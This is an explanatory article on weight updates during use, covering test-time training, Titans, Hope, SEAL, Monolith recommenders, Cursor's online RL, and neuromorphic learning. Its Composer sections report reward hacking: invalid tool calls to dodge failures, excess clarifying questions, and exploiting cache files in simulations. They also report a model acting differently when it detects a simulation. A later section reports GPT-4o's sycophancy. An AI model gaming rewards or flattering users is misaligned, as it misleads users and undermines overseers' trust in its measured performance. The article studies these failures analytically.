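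Only the MLP layers in the last quarter of the network change. (An MLP layer is a plain block of units without attention, and a transformer alternates MLP and attention layers.) Each updated block also has a second MLP that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in training. In the version with 760 million weights, about 88 million (12%) change. The weights are reset to W₀ for each new text. The model also trains on its own output, but only after it has filled a batch of 1,000 tokens, so a short answer often involves no update.

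### Better prediction, poor recall

Tandon and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 125 million to about 3 billion weights. At the largest size, their method had a lower error than full attention in predicting the next token, by roughly the same small margin at every context length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, two recurrent designs that use the same amount of computation for each token, did worse relative to full attention as the text got longer. At the largest size, their method also read a 128,000-token prompt 2.7 times faster than full attention, because its time per token doesn't grow with the length of the text.

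The lead over full attention is small. For the 760-million-weight model at 8,000 tokens, the loss was 2.805 against 2.827, equivalent to choosing among about 16.5 equally likely tokens instead of 16.9. Some of the lead appears in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update has happened. Tandon and colleagues suggest this is because their model's weights only have to suit the next batch, while a frozen model's weights have to suit every position in a text. The lead alone is therefore weak evidence that the model learns from what it reads. Stronger evidence comes from a comparison at 128,000 tokens, where a transformer with the same attention window and no updates had the highest error of all the methods tested, and adding the updates gave the lowest.

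Exact recall is a different story. The researchers hid a pass key in a long passage and asked for it back:

| Prompt length (tokens) | Share of the prompt inside the window | Full attention | Window only | Window with test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 16,000 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 46% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 100% | 26% | 24% |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 100% | 13% | 13% |
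| 128,000 | 6% | 99% | 7% | 6% |

If the pass key is equally likely to be anywhere in the prompt, a model that can see only the window should succeed at about the rate in the second column. The model with test-time training did no better, which suggests that the updates preserved almost none of the pass keys that had left the window. One would expect this from averaging the gradient over 1,000 tokens, since a random number that occurs once contributes very little to the average. Tandon and colleagues accept this loss as a consequence of compression. It would matter a good deal to a lawyer looking for one clause in a contract, but much less to someone who wants a chapter continued in the same style.

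The other weakness is slow training at short context lengths. Training requires computing gradients of gradients, which made it 3.4 times slower than ordinary training at 8,000 tokens, the length at which these models do most of their training, though it was 1.2 times faster at 128,000. Tandon and colleagues think that starting from an ordinary trained transformer would avoid most of the extra training time, but they left this for later work.

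### A separate memory: Titans

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) restricts the learning to a separate memory module, a small MLP that replaces the matrix W in the example above. Each incoming token supplies a key and a value, and the module learns to return the value for that key by reducing the squared error between its output and the value. With a single-layer memory, this gives the rule in the worked example. Attention over a limited window handles recent text.

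The full rule has two additions:

M_t = (1 − α_t)M_{t−1} + S_t

S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t∇ℓ

M is the memory's weights, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of its error. The forgetting gate α shrinks all the memory's weights at each token. At α = 0.1, an association loses half its strength in about seven tokens unless it is refreshed, and at α = 1 the gate erases the memory. The model computes α from the input, so it can keep α near 0 for a long stretch and raise it when the subject changes.

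The term S carries part of each update over to the next token. Behrouz and colleagues compare this to how people remember the minutes after a shocking event as well as the event itself. The comparison is loose, because in a single-layer memory the carried-over part only writes the earlier association again and adds nothing about the tokens that follow. But both the carry-over and the forgetting gate help in practice, since removing the carry-over cut accuracy on a long-context test from 92.7% to 87.1%, and removing the gate cut it to 85.6%.

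With 760 million weights, the best Titans variants averaged 52.5% on a set of reasoning and language tests, against 48.6% for a standard transformer and 51.4% for the strongest hybrid of attention and recurrence. On three tests of finding text hidden in 16,000-token inputs, one Titans variant scored between 95% and 98%, while an earlier test-time training design scored 88%, 4% and 0%.

Those recall scores are higher than the ones Tandon and colleagues got from a 3-billion-weight model with a similar key-and-value memory. That model found the hidden text in only 34% to 43% of cases at 16,000 tokens. They did not test Titans itself, whose forgetting gate and carry-over may explain some of the gap. But *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, reports that the original results were hard to reproduce because the paper came without code and left several design choices unspecified.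 The high recall figures remain somewhat uncertain until somebody reproduces them.

### Many speeds of learning: Hope

When a transformer is in use, its attention adapts to every token but its weights never change. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding intermediate rates of change by replacing each MLP with a chain of MLP blocks that update at different rates. A fast block might update every few hundred tokens and a slow one every few thousand. Each block keeps its weights fixed while it accumulates the learning signal over its interval, then updates them once. The fast blocks learn new material quickly but soon overwrite it. Because the slow blocks change less, they keep it longer, so the model can partly recover what the fast blocks have lost.

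Their model, Hope, follows this plan and also replaces attention with a modified Titans memory. This memory computes its own keys, values and learning rates as it reads, using weights that also change, so nearly every weight in the model can change during use. Behrouz and Razaviyayn's group goes further than Tandon's by arguing for systems with no separate training and test phases.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from early 2026, describes the experiment most directly relevant to forgetting. The researchers took a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, kept its attention layers, replaced its MLPs with the multi-speed chains, and trained it on another 15 billion tokens. The model then had to learn to translate two languages with few written sources, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from material in its input. With ordinary in-context learning, it lost much of the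 first language when it learned the second. With blocks that updated at three different speeds, it translated each language nearly as well as when it had learned only that one.

The test used a sequence of only two languages, and the full Hope model, which the group trained with up to 1.3 billion weights, did worse than transformers on short recall tests. Gabe Goodhart, the IBM architect quoted earlier, told IBM's publication that the results do not solve forgetting, but suggest that spreading updates over several timescales reduces interference.

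### One rewrite per prompt

All of these designs need a model built or heavily retrained for the purpose. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, preprint, June 2026) instead starts from released models with full attention and changes as little as possible. While reading, the models update only the "down-projections" in selected MLPs, the matrices that turn a block's internal activity into its output. The models first need a comparatively short round of extra training, on 0.1 to 2 billion tokens.

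In use, the model reads the whole prompt once with its weights fixed. At each selected layer, the software takes the block's internal activity at each position as a key and a transformed copy of the layer's input at the next position as its value. It then solves for the single change to the matrix that best maps all the keys to their values, with a penalty on large changes. The model writes its answer with the altered matrix, and the software then restores the original.

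Solving for everything together would give W = (2, −1.5) in the earlier example without repeated passes. Ouyang and colleagues found that this joint solution raised the average score of an 8-billion-weight Llama model on a long-context benchmark from 55.8% to 59.7%. When they instead multiplied each error by its key and added up the results, ignoring the overlap between keys, the score fell from 55.8% to 12.6%.

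With the method, four models of 0.6 to 8 billion weights scored 2.9 to 4.1 points higher than their released versions. For three of the four, the same extra training without the rewriting lowered the score, so the rewriting also made up for that loss. The evidence from real documents is weaker. On 215 multiple-choice questions, the Llama model went from 25.6% to 31.2%, a difference of 12 questions. Each question has four options, so the starting score was about what guessing would give.

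### Models that write their own training data

SEAL, the system in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), works on a slower cycle. The model learns indirectly from the text it reads, by writing a "self-edit" that an ordinary training procedure then applies. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, including the software around the model. In both projects, self-edits consist of training examples and settings such as the learning rate.

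The model learns to write good self-edits by trial and error. It writes 15 self-edits for each practice task, the software trains a separate copy of the model on each one, and every copy attempts a test question. The next round of training reinforces the self-edits whose copies answered correctly. On new tasks that required inferring a rule from a few examples, 72.5% of the self-edits from a 1-billion-weight Llama model led to a correct answer, compared with 20% without the practice. The same model solved none of the tasks when it had the examples in its prompt but no weight update.

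The last comparison is a rare direct test of updating weights against learning from context, and updating weights worked clearly better. But the model was tiny by current standards, and a larger one might have inferred the rules from its prompt. SEAL also needs a full round of training for each attempt, which is a lot of computation for one puzzle.

The five methods differ most in how much of the model they change and for how long:

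| Method | Weights that change | How often | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end test-time training | MLP layers in the last quarter of the network | Every 1,000 tokens | Before each new text |
| Titans | A separate memory module | With each token, computed in batches | Each text starts from an initial memory |
| Hope | Nearly all, at different speeds | After short intervals for fast blocks and long ones for slow blocks | Left to whoever deploys it |
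| Next-token rewriting (Ouyang and colleagues) | Output matrices of selected MLPs | Once per prompt | After each answer |
| SEAL | Whichever weights the training step adjusts | Once per self-edit | Each trial starts from the same model |

Pacchiardi and colleagues' standard for learning from deployment requires a change of weights that persists across sessions. By that standard, a model that returns to W₀ after every text has learned no more than a chatbot with a long context window. Developers can test such a model much like a frozen one, because every text starts from the same weights. But resetting can limit performance. Tandon and colleagues cite earlier work in which a robot arm that adapted to its own video stream improved much more without resets between inputs.

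### Whether the weights need to change at all

In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning in language models a "huge huge problem" and doubted that anyone would solve it within a few years. According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him some months later. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that his company had some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks the question distracts researchers, because larger versions of existing systems will become indistinguishable from human learners without any special method.

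Patel and Amodei are partly talking about different things. Patel complains that a model doesn't get better at a job over months, as an employee does. Amodei doesn't commit to any mechanism in his remark, and a long context window with good notes might satisfy him.

The first argument for notes is that frozen models can already do a lot with them. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about as much as a 300-page book. When a coding agent fills its window, it writes a summary of its work and continues from that, and files such as CLAUDE.md carry instructions from one session to the next. The *Overhang* essay mentions that METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, allowed up to 8 million tokens per task when the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a window of 200,000. An agent that used the full allowance would fill the equivalent of 40 windows, connected only by summaries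 and files.

The essay favors updating weights over relying on summaries, partly because each summary drops details and the errors accumulate over repeated rounds. Its main argument, which is more speculative, is that a model learning from its context probably recombines concepts it already has, while updating its weights could give it new ones. An employee's knowledge of how an office really works may require such new concepts, since nobody has fully written it down.

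A reader of the essay raised the practical objection that the long texts used for training are mostly books, PDFs and snippets joined together, which rarely show anyone failing at something, getting feedback and improving. An outer loop can only prepare a model for the kind of learning that its training texts reward. On this view, Titans might already be capable of crude learning on the job without anyone knowing.

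The experiments so far do little to settle Patel's question. Most of these methods reset their weights, so they compete with long context windows on efficiency and don't test learning from months of experience. SEAL and the translation experiment suggest that weights can hold something that context can't, but both used small models and very few tasks. These methods also needn't replace attention. Ouyang and colleagues keep full attention and add weight updates, which seems more promising than relying on compressed weights to recall a pass key.

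Progress towards products has been slower than Douglas's forecast implied, though the forecast runs until the end of December. At the start of 2026, the *Overhang* essay found no frontier model that learned by updating its weights during use, but noted that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had mentioned that future Gemini models could incorporate Titans. In June, Ouyang and colleagues still listed models with more than 8 billion weights as future work.

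### What personal weights would cost

For a model's changes to last, someone has to store and run them. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 GB, so a thousand personal copies would need 140 TB.

Reading personal copies of the weights from memory is a bigger problem than storing them. The hardware has to read the weights to produce each token, and providers keep this affordable by serving many users in one batch. If 100 users share a copy, one read of 140 GB produces a token for each of them, but if each user had a personal copy, the hardware would have to read 14 TB to produce those 100 tokens.

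Providers therefore share one copy among users and, if they personalise it, add a small set of extra weights. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a large matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes Wx + B(Ax). If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains 67 million weights. With 16 columns in B and 16 rows in A, the adapter contains about 262,000, 0.4% as many. The hardware can compute Wx for the whole batch together and then add each user's small correction. Google already lets business customers adapt its Gemini models this way. According to Transformer, an adapter can make small changes to a model but cannot repurpose it for an unrelated subject.

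Weights that change only for the length of one text take much less memory than full copies of the model, and can take less than a transformer's stored keys and values. The 88 million changing weights in Tandon and colleagues' 760-million-weight model take up 176 MB per text at 16 bits, and its attention window needs about 1.2 GB more. A transformer of the same dimensions would need about 19 GB to store the keys and values for all 128,000 tokens. However, a single read of the changing layers from memory can't serve several users, because each user's text produces different weights. Titans also has to store the carried-over updates, which doubles its module's memory use. Hope is affected most, because users can share almost none of its weights.

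Updating weights is more economical when many people use the same changed weights. The *Overhang* essay describes a hypothetical company that pays for a model that trains continually on its code, documents and internal messages. One such copy could cost much less than the $200,000 or more that the company pays a senior engineer each year. The company would also have to keep testing its copy, since further training can weaken a model's refusals and anything else it has learned. It is cheaper to train a single shared model on data from everyone's sessions and release the new version to all users at once, as many recommender systems already do.

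## Recommenders and coding assistants retrained from live use

For years, recommendation systems have updated a shared set of weights from their users' behaviour, because their data changes unusually fast. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) write in *Monolith* that patterns in images and language barely develop over centuries (an exaggeration, at least for language), while a user's interests can shift within a minute. Monolith is the recommendation system they built at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, where it has run in production for advertising, among other uses.

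A recommendation model has two kinds of weights. The dense weights form an ordinary network and are used in every prediction. The sparse weights are stored in embedding tables, which hold one row of numbers for each user, video or ad. The model reads only the rows it needs for each prediction. The tables account for most of a model's size, which can reach several terabytes.

Updating one user's row doesn't change any other row, which avoids much of the interference that damaged the small memory matrix in the worked example on test-time training. Many recommenders save memory by making some IDs share a row, so one person's clicks alter another's recommendations. Liu and colleagues compared the two designs on 25 million film ratings. In the shared design, about 8% of user IDs and 3% of film IDs shared a row, and the model with separate rows made better predictions throughout. To stop the tables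 growing forever, Monolith ignores IDs that have appeared only a few times and deletes rows that have been inactive for a set period.

### From a click to a new weight

Suppose a user taps an ad for running shoes. The system has already logged the features behind its prediction, such as the user and the ad, and it records the tap in a second log. The two records may arrive out of order, so a program called the joiner pairs them by a key unique to that request. People sometimes buy a product days after seeing it, so the joiner keeps older features on disk and recent ones in memory. The paired record is a training example, with the tap as the correct answer.

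A missing tap is harder to interpret because the user may still tap later. *CS3* (2026) describes another deployed recommender, in which each displayed item's log becomes training data only after a waiting period. Waiting longer mislabels fewer slow buyers as uninterested but makes the data older, and faster hardware doesn't remove this delay.

Most displayed items get no tap, so Monolith trains on only a sample of the ignored ones, which inflates its predicted tap rates. If 100 of 10,000 displayed ads get a tap and the system keeps 1% of the rest, the model trains on 100 taps and 99 non-taps and predicts a tap rate of about 50%. The serving software corrects this by multiplying the predicted odds by the sampling rate. The odds become 100/99 × 0.01, or about 0.0101, which corresponds to the actual tap rate of 1%.

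A training machine reads an example recording a user's tap, fetches the weights it needs from a training server, computes the error and sends back the updates. Users get their recommendations from a separate serving server, which has its own copy of the weights, so the tap doesn't affect recommendations until the training server sends the new values there.

Sending several terabytes every minute would overload the network, and the serving machines would need twice the memory to receive a new model while still running the old one. Monolith therefore keeps a list of the IDs whose rows have changed since the last transfer and sends only those rows, about once a minute. In an example from Liu and colleagues, 100,000 rows have changed and each holds 1,024 numbers, which comes to about 400 MB at four bytes per number.

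The training server sends the dense weights to the serving machines only once a day, when traffic is lowest. These weights change slowly because every example contributes to them, so one more minute of data has little effect, whereas a new video's embedding row may get most of its training in the first few hours. Liu and colleagues saw no conspicuous loss from the delay. For most of the day, though, users get predictions from last night's dense weights combined with embeddings from a minute ago, a combination that never existed on the training server. Reproducing a particular recommendation would require both versions.

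### How much faster updates are worth

To measure the value of frequent updates, Liu and colleagues used seven days of ad-click data published by the advertising company Criteo. They trained a model on the first five days and split the last two into 10, 50 or 100 pieces. The model predicted the clicks in each piece before training on it. A comparison model stopped learning after day five. Each score is an AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random clicked ad above a random unclicked one.

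| Time between updates | With online training | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Updating every five hours gives about two thirds of the gain, and shortening the interval from one hour to 30 minutes adds only 0.02 percentage points. Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval should be as short as possible, but this experiment only weakly supports updating every minute.

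Their live test produced much larger figures. Online training improved the AUC of one of ByteDance's ad models by between 14.0% and 18.1% over batch training on each of seven days. Liu and colleagues don't give the starting AUC or the age of the batch-trained model, and a month-old model is much easier to beat than yesterday's. The test is good evidence that ByteDance needed to keep updating this model, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from updating it every minute.

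Engineers have kept shortening the delay anyway. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) reports that systems that train on one cluster of machines and serve from another still have delays of several minutes. It proposes learning on the serving machines themselves, through small low-rank updates like LoRA's, but training there can slow down predictions that have to arrive within about 20 milliseconds. *Memory Layer* (2026) keeps the two clusters and cuts the delay from about five minutes to about 20 seconds. Its software copies changed rows when they are already in the graphics processor's fast memory for the next training step, then sends a batch every 15 seconds.

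Some engineers are more cautious with the dense weights. *Causality Enhancement for Cross-Domain Recommendation* (2025) describes a deployed system that retrains the full model daily. During the day, it freezes the dense weights of its central module and updates only the tables, to keep the module's learned representations stable.

Monolith saves a snapshot of its training servers only once a day. Its designers were surprised that this was enough, because they had expected frequent updates to require frequent snapshots. With 1,000 servers and a 0.01% chance that any one of them fails on a given day, a failure happens about every ten days. If the model has 15 million daily users spread evenly over the servers, each failure loses up to a day of updates for 15,000 of them, and recommendation quality barely drops.

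That calculation covers hardware failures, which hit one server in a thousand. A burst of fraudulent clicks or a bug in the joiner could corrupt rows on all the servers at once, and the last clean snapshot might then be a day old.

### Cursor Tab and the value of suggesting nothing

Frequent retraining of language models from live use is newer. The clearest public examples come from Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models. (SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November.)

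Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion with the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. To reduce unwanted suggestions, they trained Tab itself rather than adding a separate filter like the one GitHub had used for its rival product Copilot, which estimated from 11 features whether a suggestion was worth showing. They used reinforcement learning, in which software gives each action a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely.

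In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will show suggestions only above that threshold. The real reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

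The training method, known as policy gradient, estimates how to change the weights from

∇J = E[r · ∇log π(a | s)]

where J is the average reward, r the reward for one action and π(a | s) the probability that the model takes action a in situation s. E is an average over the actions of the current model. After an update, the suggestions already collected came from a slightly different model, and using them as if they were new would bias the estimate. Jackson and colleagues therefore release each new checkpoint to users in order to collect data for the next one, a cycle that takes them 1.5 to 2 hours. In conventional development, training ends before release. Here every release is a step in training.

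The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming both models had the same opportunities to make suggestions, users accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and were interrupted less often. For example, if the old acceptance rate was 25%, users would have accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions and rejected 75. The new model would have made 79 suggestions instead, of which users would have accepted about 25 and rejected 54.

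### A new Composer every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can read files, edit them and run commands over a long session. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes its main training in simulated sessions on realistic coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the user is the hard part to simulate, because a simulated computer can be close to perfect but a model of the user introduces errors. In March 2026 Cursor announced that it was also training Composer on sessions with real users.

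Cursor retrains its Composer model in cycles of about five hours, so it can release several checkpoints a day. In each cycle, it collects billions of tokens from use of the current checkpoint, turns users' responses into rewards, and updates all the weights. Before release, engineers run the new checkpoint on their evaluation suites to check for significant regressions. The company calls this "real-time RL", although the weights stay fixed between releases.

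The main suite, CursorBench, uses tasks from the company's own engineers. The median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks, and the requests are shorter and vaguer. Other suites test behaviour, such as whether the model leaves the code unchanged when the user only asks a question.

For Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues report these changes from an A/B test, in which different users get different versions:

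- Edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%.
- Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.
- Latency, the time users wait, fell by 10.3%.

These are the company's own figures, without sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures may also overlap with the reward. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano declined to describe the reward signal, beyond saying that in live training Cursor looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about an output. If training rewards the absence of complaints, a fall in complaints shows that training worked as intended but is weaker evidence that the code got better.

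Cassano also says Cursor still needs simulated training because people won't use a bad model, so it would never get the feedback it needs to become a good one. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which runs the model for Cursor, describes live training as a useful extra on top of simulated training. He says a simulation can compare 16 or even 128 attempts at the same task, while a live session provides only one. A bad attempt in a simulation also wastes some computing time instead of reaching a customer.

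### Two ways Composer exploited its reward

A model "reward hacks" when it scores well without doing what the designers wanted. Live training gave Composer new opportunities to do this, because every part of the software that collects and scores user data can contain a mistake to exploit.

The first exploit involved tool calls, the instructions an agent issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor's software originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and over many updates Composer shifted towards making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If success earns +1 and failure −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task, a genuine attempt earns −0.6 on average. An invalid call earns 0 because the example never reaches training. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they noticed the problem, but they fixed it by keeping these examples and scoring them as failures.

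The second exploit was less obvious. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor couldn't simply penalise questions, because a good assistant asks them when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never made asking another question worse than editing the code, so without a change the share of responses containing edits would have kept falling steeply. The engineers noticed the decline by monitoring the editing rate, then changed the reward to stabilise it.

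Tab's reward is also zero when the model does nothing, but its designers chose that value so that the model would not make suggestions that were unlikely to be accepted. For Composer, nobody had worked out what the reward for doing nothing should be.

### Whether real users expose such exploits

Jackson and colleagues argue that users partly police live training. People trying to finish their work will notice when a model cheats, so each exploit "essentially becomes a bug report", whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that scores higher must be better. That is true, but it doesn't apply to exploits, which are by definition cases where the reward does not capture what users want.

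The two examples support the argument less than one might expect. Users may well have found the broken calls and endless questions irritating, but their irritation didn't correct the reward. In the first case, the software was throwing away the relevant examples. In the second, engineers noticed the editing rate falling on a chart. Users supplied the data, but somebody had to decide to plot it and recognise that the fall was a problem.

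The same kind of monitoring also works on simulated tasks, without users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted program feature. On one task, the model recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. On another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing library interface. Cursor found both exploits with automated monitoring tools.

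Those tricks depended on the task being artificial, since real customers rarely delete a feature and ask for it back. Cassano also says the model sometimes detects that it is in a simulated environment and tries tricks it wouldn't use in production. Training on real work removes these exploits but adds others that depend on how the company collects and scores feedback.

I expect users to be good at exposing failures they meet quickly, such as code that doesn't run. They are much less likely to expose a security flaw that nobody discovers for six months, and they may reward a model for telling them what they want to hear.

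### When users liked the wrong thing

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-known example of that last problem. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that was trained partly on user feedback, though it was an ordinary release with no live training loop. OpenAI had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that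 the feedback reward probably added to the shift toward sycophancy because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

OpenAI tested the update far longer and more broadly than a five-hour cycle allows. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test liked the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users, which it later called the wrong decision.

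The A/B test failed because, like the reward, it depended on whether people liked an answer at the time, so the behaviour that the reward had encouraged also passed the test. Composer's count of dissatisfied follow-ups has the same weakness, since a coding agent that flattered its users might well receive fewer complaints. Whether an edit stays in the codebase is a better measure, because it depends partly on what happens after the conversation.

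### Testing an update and taking it back

Monolith's new embeddings take effect as soon as they reach the serving server, and Liu and colleagues don't describe any test before that. Cursor runs its evaluation suites before releasing an updated Composer. The difference makes sense because a bad Composer update can do more damage. A bad value in one video's embedding mostly affects recommendations of that video, and training on data from the next few thousand viewers will tend to correct it. Composer's updates change all the weights, so training on one company's Python code could affect how the model handles other users' databases. Composer also runs commands on people's computers, where mistakes can do more harm than an unwanted video.

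Cursor's schedule limits these tests, however, since they have to fit inside the five hours along with everything else. A slow test, such as checking whether code is still easy to maintain after a month, can't be finished in time for a release due the same day.

Cursor can reverse an update simply by reloading an earlier checkpoint. Dzhulgakov says that sending new weights to a distant cluster usually takes less than a minute, and that swapping them in pauses the serving software for about 30 seconds. Monolith overwrites its rows in place, so undoing a widespread error would mean restoring a snapshot and losing every good update made after it.

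Noticing the problem can take much longer. OpenAI finished releasing its update on a Friday and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This reduced the harm without changing any weights. On Monday OpenAI began a full return to the old model, which took about 24 hours.

If Cursor took two days to notice a similar fault, it could have released nine more checkpoints by then, each trained partly on sessions with a faulty predecessor. The engineers would have to decide which checkpoint to restore and what to do with the faulty models' sessions, which would still be in the logs after the old weights were restored.

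### How outputs shape the next training data

A recommender learns only about the items it displays. Suppose 10% of viewers click on video A and 12% would click on video B, but B's first few viewers happened to ignore it, so the model estimates B's click rate at 5%. A system that always shows the video with the higher estimate will keep showing A. Updating every 20 seconds doesn't help, because no new data about B arrives. The AUC on live traffic won't reveal the mistake either, since it covers only the videos that people saw. To correct the estimate, the system has to show B occasionally, though this kind of test loses some clicks whenever the low estimate turns out to be right.

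Tab has a milder version of this problem. Policy gradient methods choose actions partly at random, so they do some exploring, but less and less as the model becomes confident. Suppose a single weight w sets the probability π of showing a certain suggestion, through the sigmoid function. With the simplified reward, the average update to w is proportional to

π(1 − π)(p − 0.25)

The first part, π(1 − π), falls from 0.25 at π = 0.5 to about 0.01 at π = 0.01, so learning is roughly 25 times slower. If programmers started to welcome a suggestion that Tab had almost stopped making, Tab would be slow to start making it again.

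The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems that keep learning to limit feedback loops of this kind. For coding agents, feedback will probably take longer to arrive. Composer currently gets most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work alone for hours at a time. Users will then judge finished work, which will provide a clearer but less frequent signal and make it harder to tell which of several hundred actions caused the result.

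The data can also outlast the model that helped produce it. Cursor trained Composer 2.5's successor, Grok 4.5, jointly with SpaceXAI. According to Cursor, the training used trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of developers working with coding agents. If an earlier agent had a bad habit that users tolerated, those records may contain examples of it, and reloading an old Composer checkpoint would not remove them.

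## Learning on a neuromorphic chip

Cursor and ByteDance collect data from their users, retrain on central machines and send out the new weights. A household robot that meets an unfamiliar object may not have the connection or the time to wait for new weights. It could instead learn on board, from one labelled video frame at a time, if the learning used little enough power. Ordinary processors are inefficient at this kind of learning. Neuromorphic chips, whose design borrows from the nervous system, are an attempt to do it more efficiently.

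### Spikes and nearby memory

An ordinary processor keeps the weights in a memory separate from its arithmetic units. According to *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026), moving data between the two increasingly limits speed and energy efficiency. To update a weight, the processor has to fetch it, compute the new value and write it back. Training on a batch uses each fetched weight for many examples, just as serving many users from one copy of a model uses each fetched weight for many requests. A system that learns from each example as it arrives has to fetch the weights again every time. A GPU also takes a fixed time to launch each operation, however small the operation is.

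A neuromorphic chip has many small cores, each with its own memory beside the circuits that use it. Its neurons communicate in spikes. Each neuron adds incoming signals to a running total, sends a spike when the total crosses a threshold, and then resets the total. Neurons send nothing between spikes, so the cores can skip much of the work when there is little activity, which is called event-driven computation.

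The running total is part of the network's state, and spikes alone don't change any weights. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) cites IBM's TrueNorth as an example of a chip that uses weights trained elsewhere, whereas Intel's Loihi chips have built-in circuits for updating weights. Loihi 2, the current research version, has 128 cores and supports up to a million neurons.

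### How the chip learns from one frame

*Real-time Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (Hajizada, Rager and colleagues, 2025, revised October 2026) describes CLP-SNN, a system that learns to recognise objects. The initials stand for "continually learning prototypes" and "spiking neural network". A prototype is a stored example of what an object looks like, and the chip holds it in the input weights of one neuron.

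An ordinary image network with fixed weights first converts each video frame into 1,280 numbers, called features. The software scales this list to length one, and the prototypes have length one too. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products therefore gives their similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. The chip then processes the frame as follows:

1. The input neurons fire together, each sending a spike that carries the value of one feature. Every prototype neuron's total jumps to its similarity with the frame.
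2. All the totals rise by the same amount at each time step, so the most similar prototype reaches the threshold first.
3. The first spike resets the other prototype neurons. A host computer looks up the winner's class, such as "mug", and compares it with the correct label.
4. The host sends back feedback, r, which is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.
5. If no prototype fires within 11 time steps, a separate neuron signals that the object is new, and the chip stores the frame as a new prototype.

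In one of the experiments, each time step adds 0.024 to the totals, and a prototype needs a similarity of at least 0.71 to fire in time, which implies a threshold of about 0.974. A prototype with similarity 0.90 fires at step 4. One with similarity 0.80 would fire at step 8, but the first spike resets it. No part of the chip has to gather all the similarities and compare them. However, prototypes with similarities of 0.900 and 0.895 both fire at step 4, and the host has to break the tie.

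### Updating a prototype without measuring its length

The original CLP algorithm, which doesn't use spikes, moves the winning prototype towards the frame after a correct answer and away from it after a wrong one. It then rescales the prototype to length one so that no prototype wins just by being long. Rescaling requires the sum of all 1,280 squared weights. On Loihi 2, this would mean collecting weights from separate memory locations, computing the length centrally and writing every weight back, which would lose the advantage of nearby memory.

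Hajizada and colleagues replace both steps with one local rule:

Δw = α(r·x − |r|·y·w)

Here w is the prototype, x the frame, y their similarity and α the prototype's learning rate. Updating each weight requires only its value, its input and a few numbers the neuron already has. The first term turns the prototype towards or away from the frame, and the second counteracts the growth in the prototype's length.

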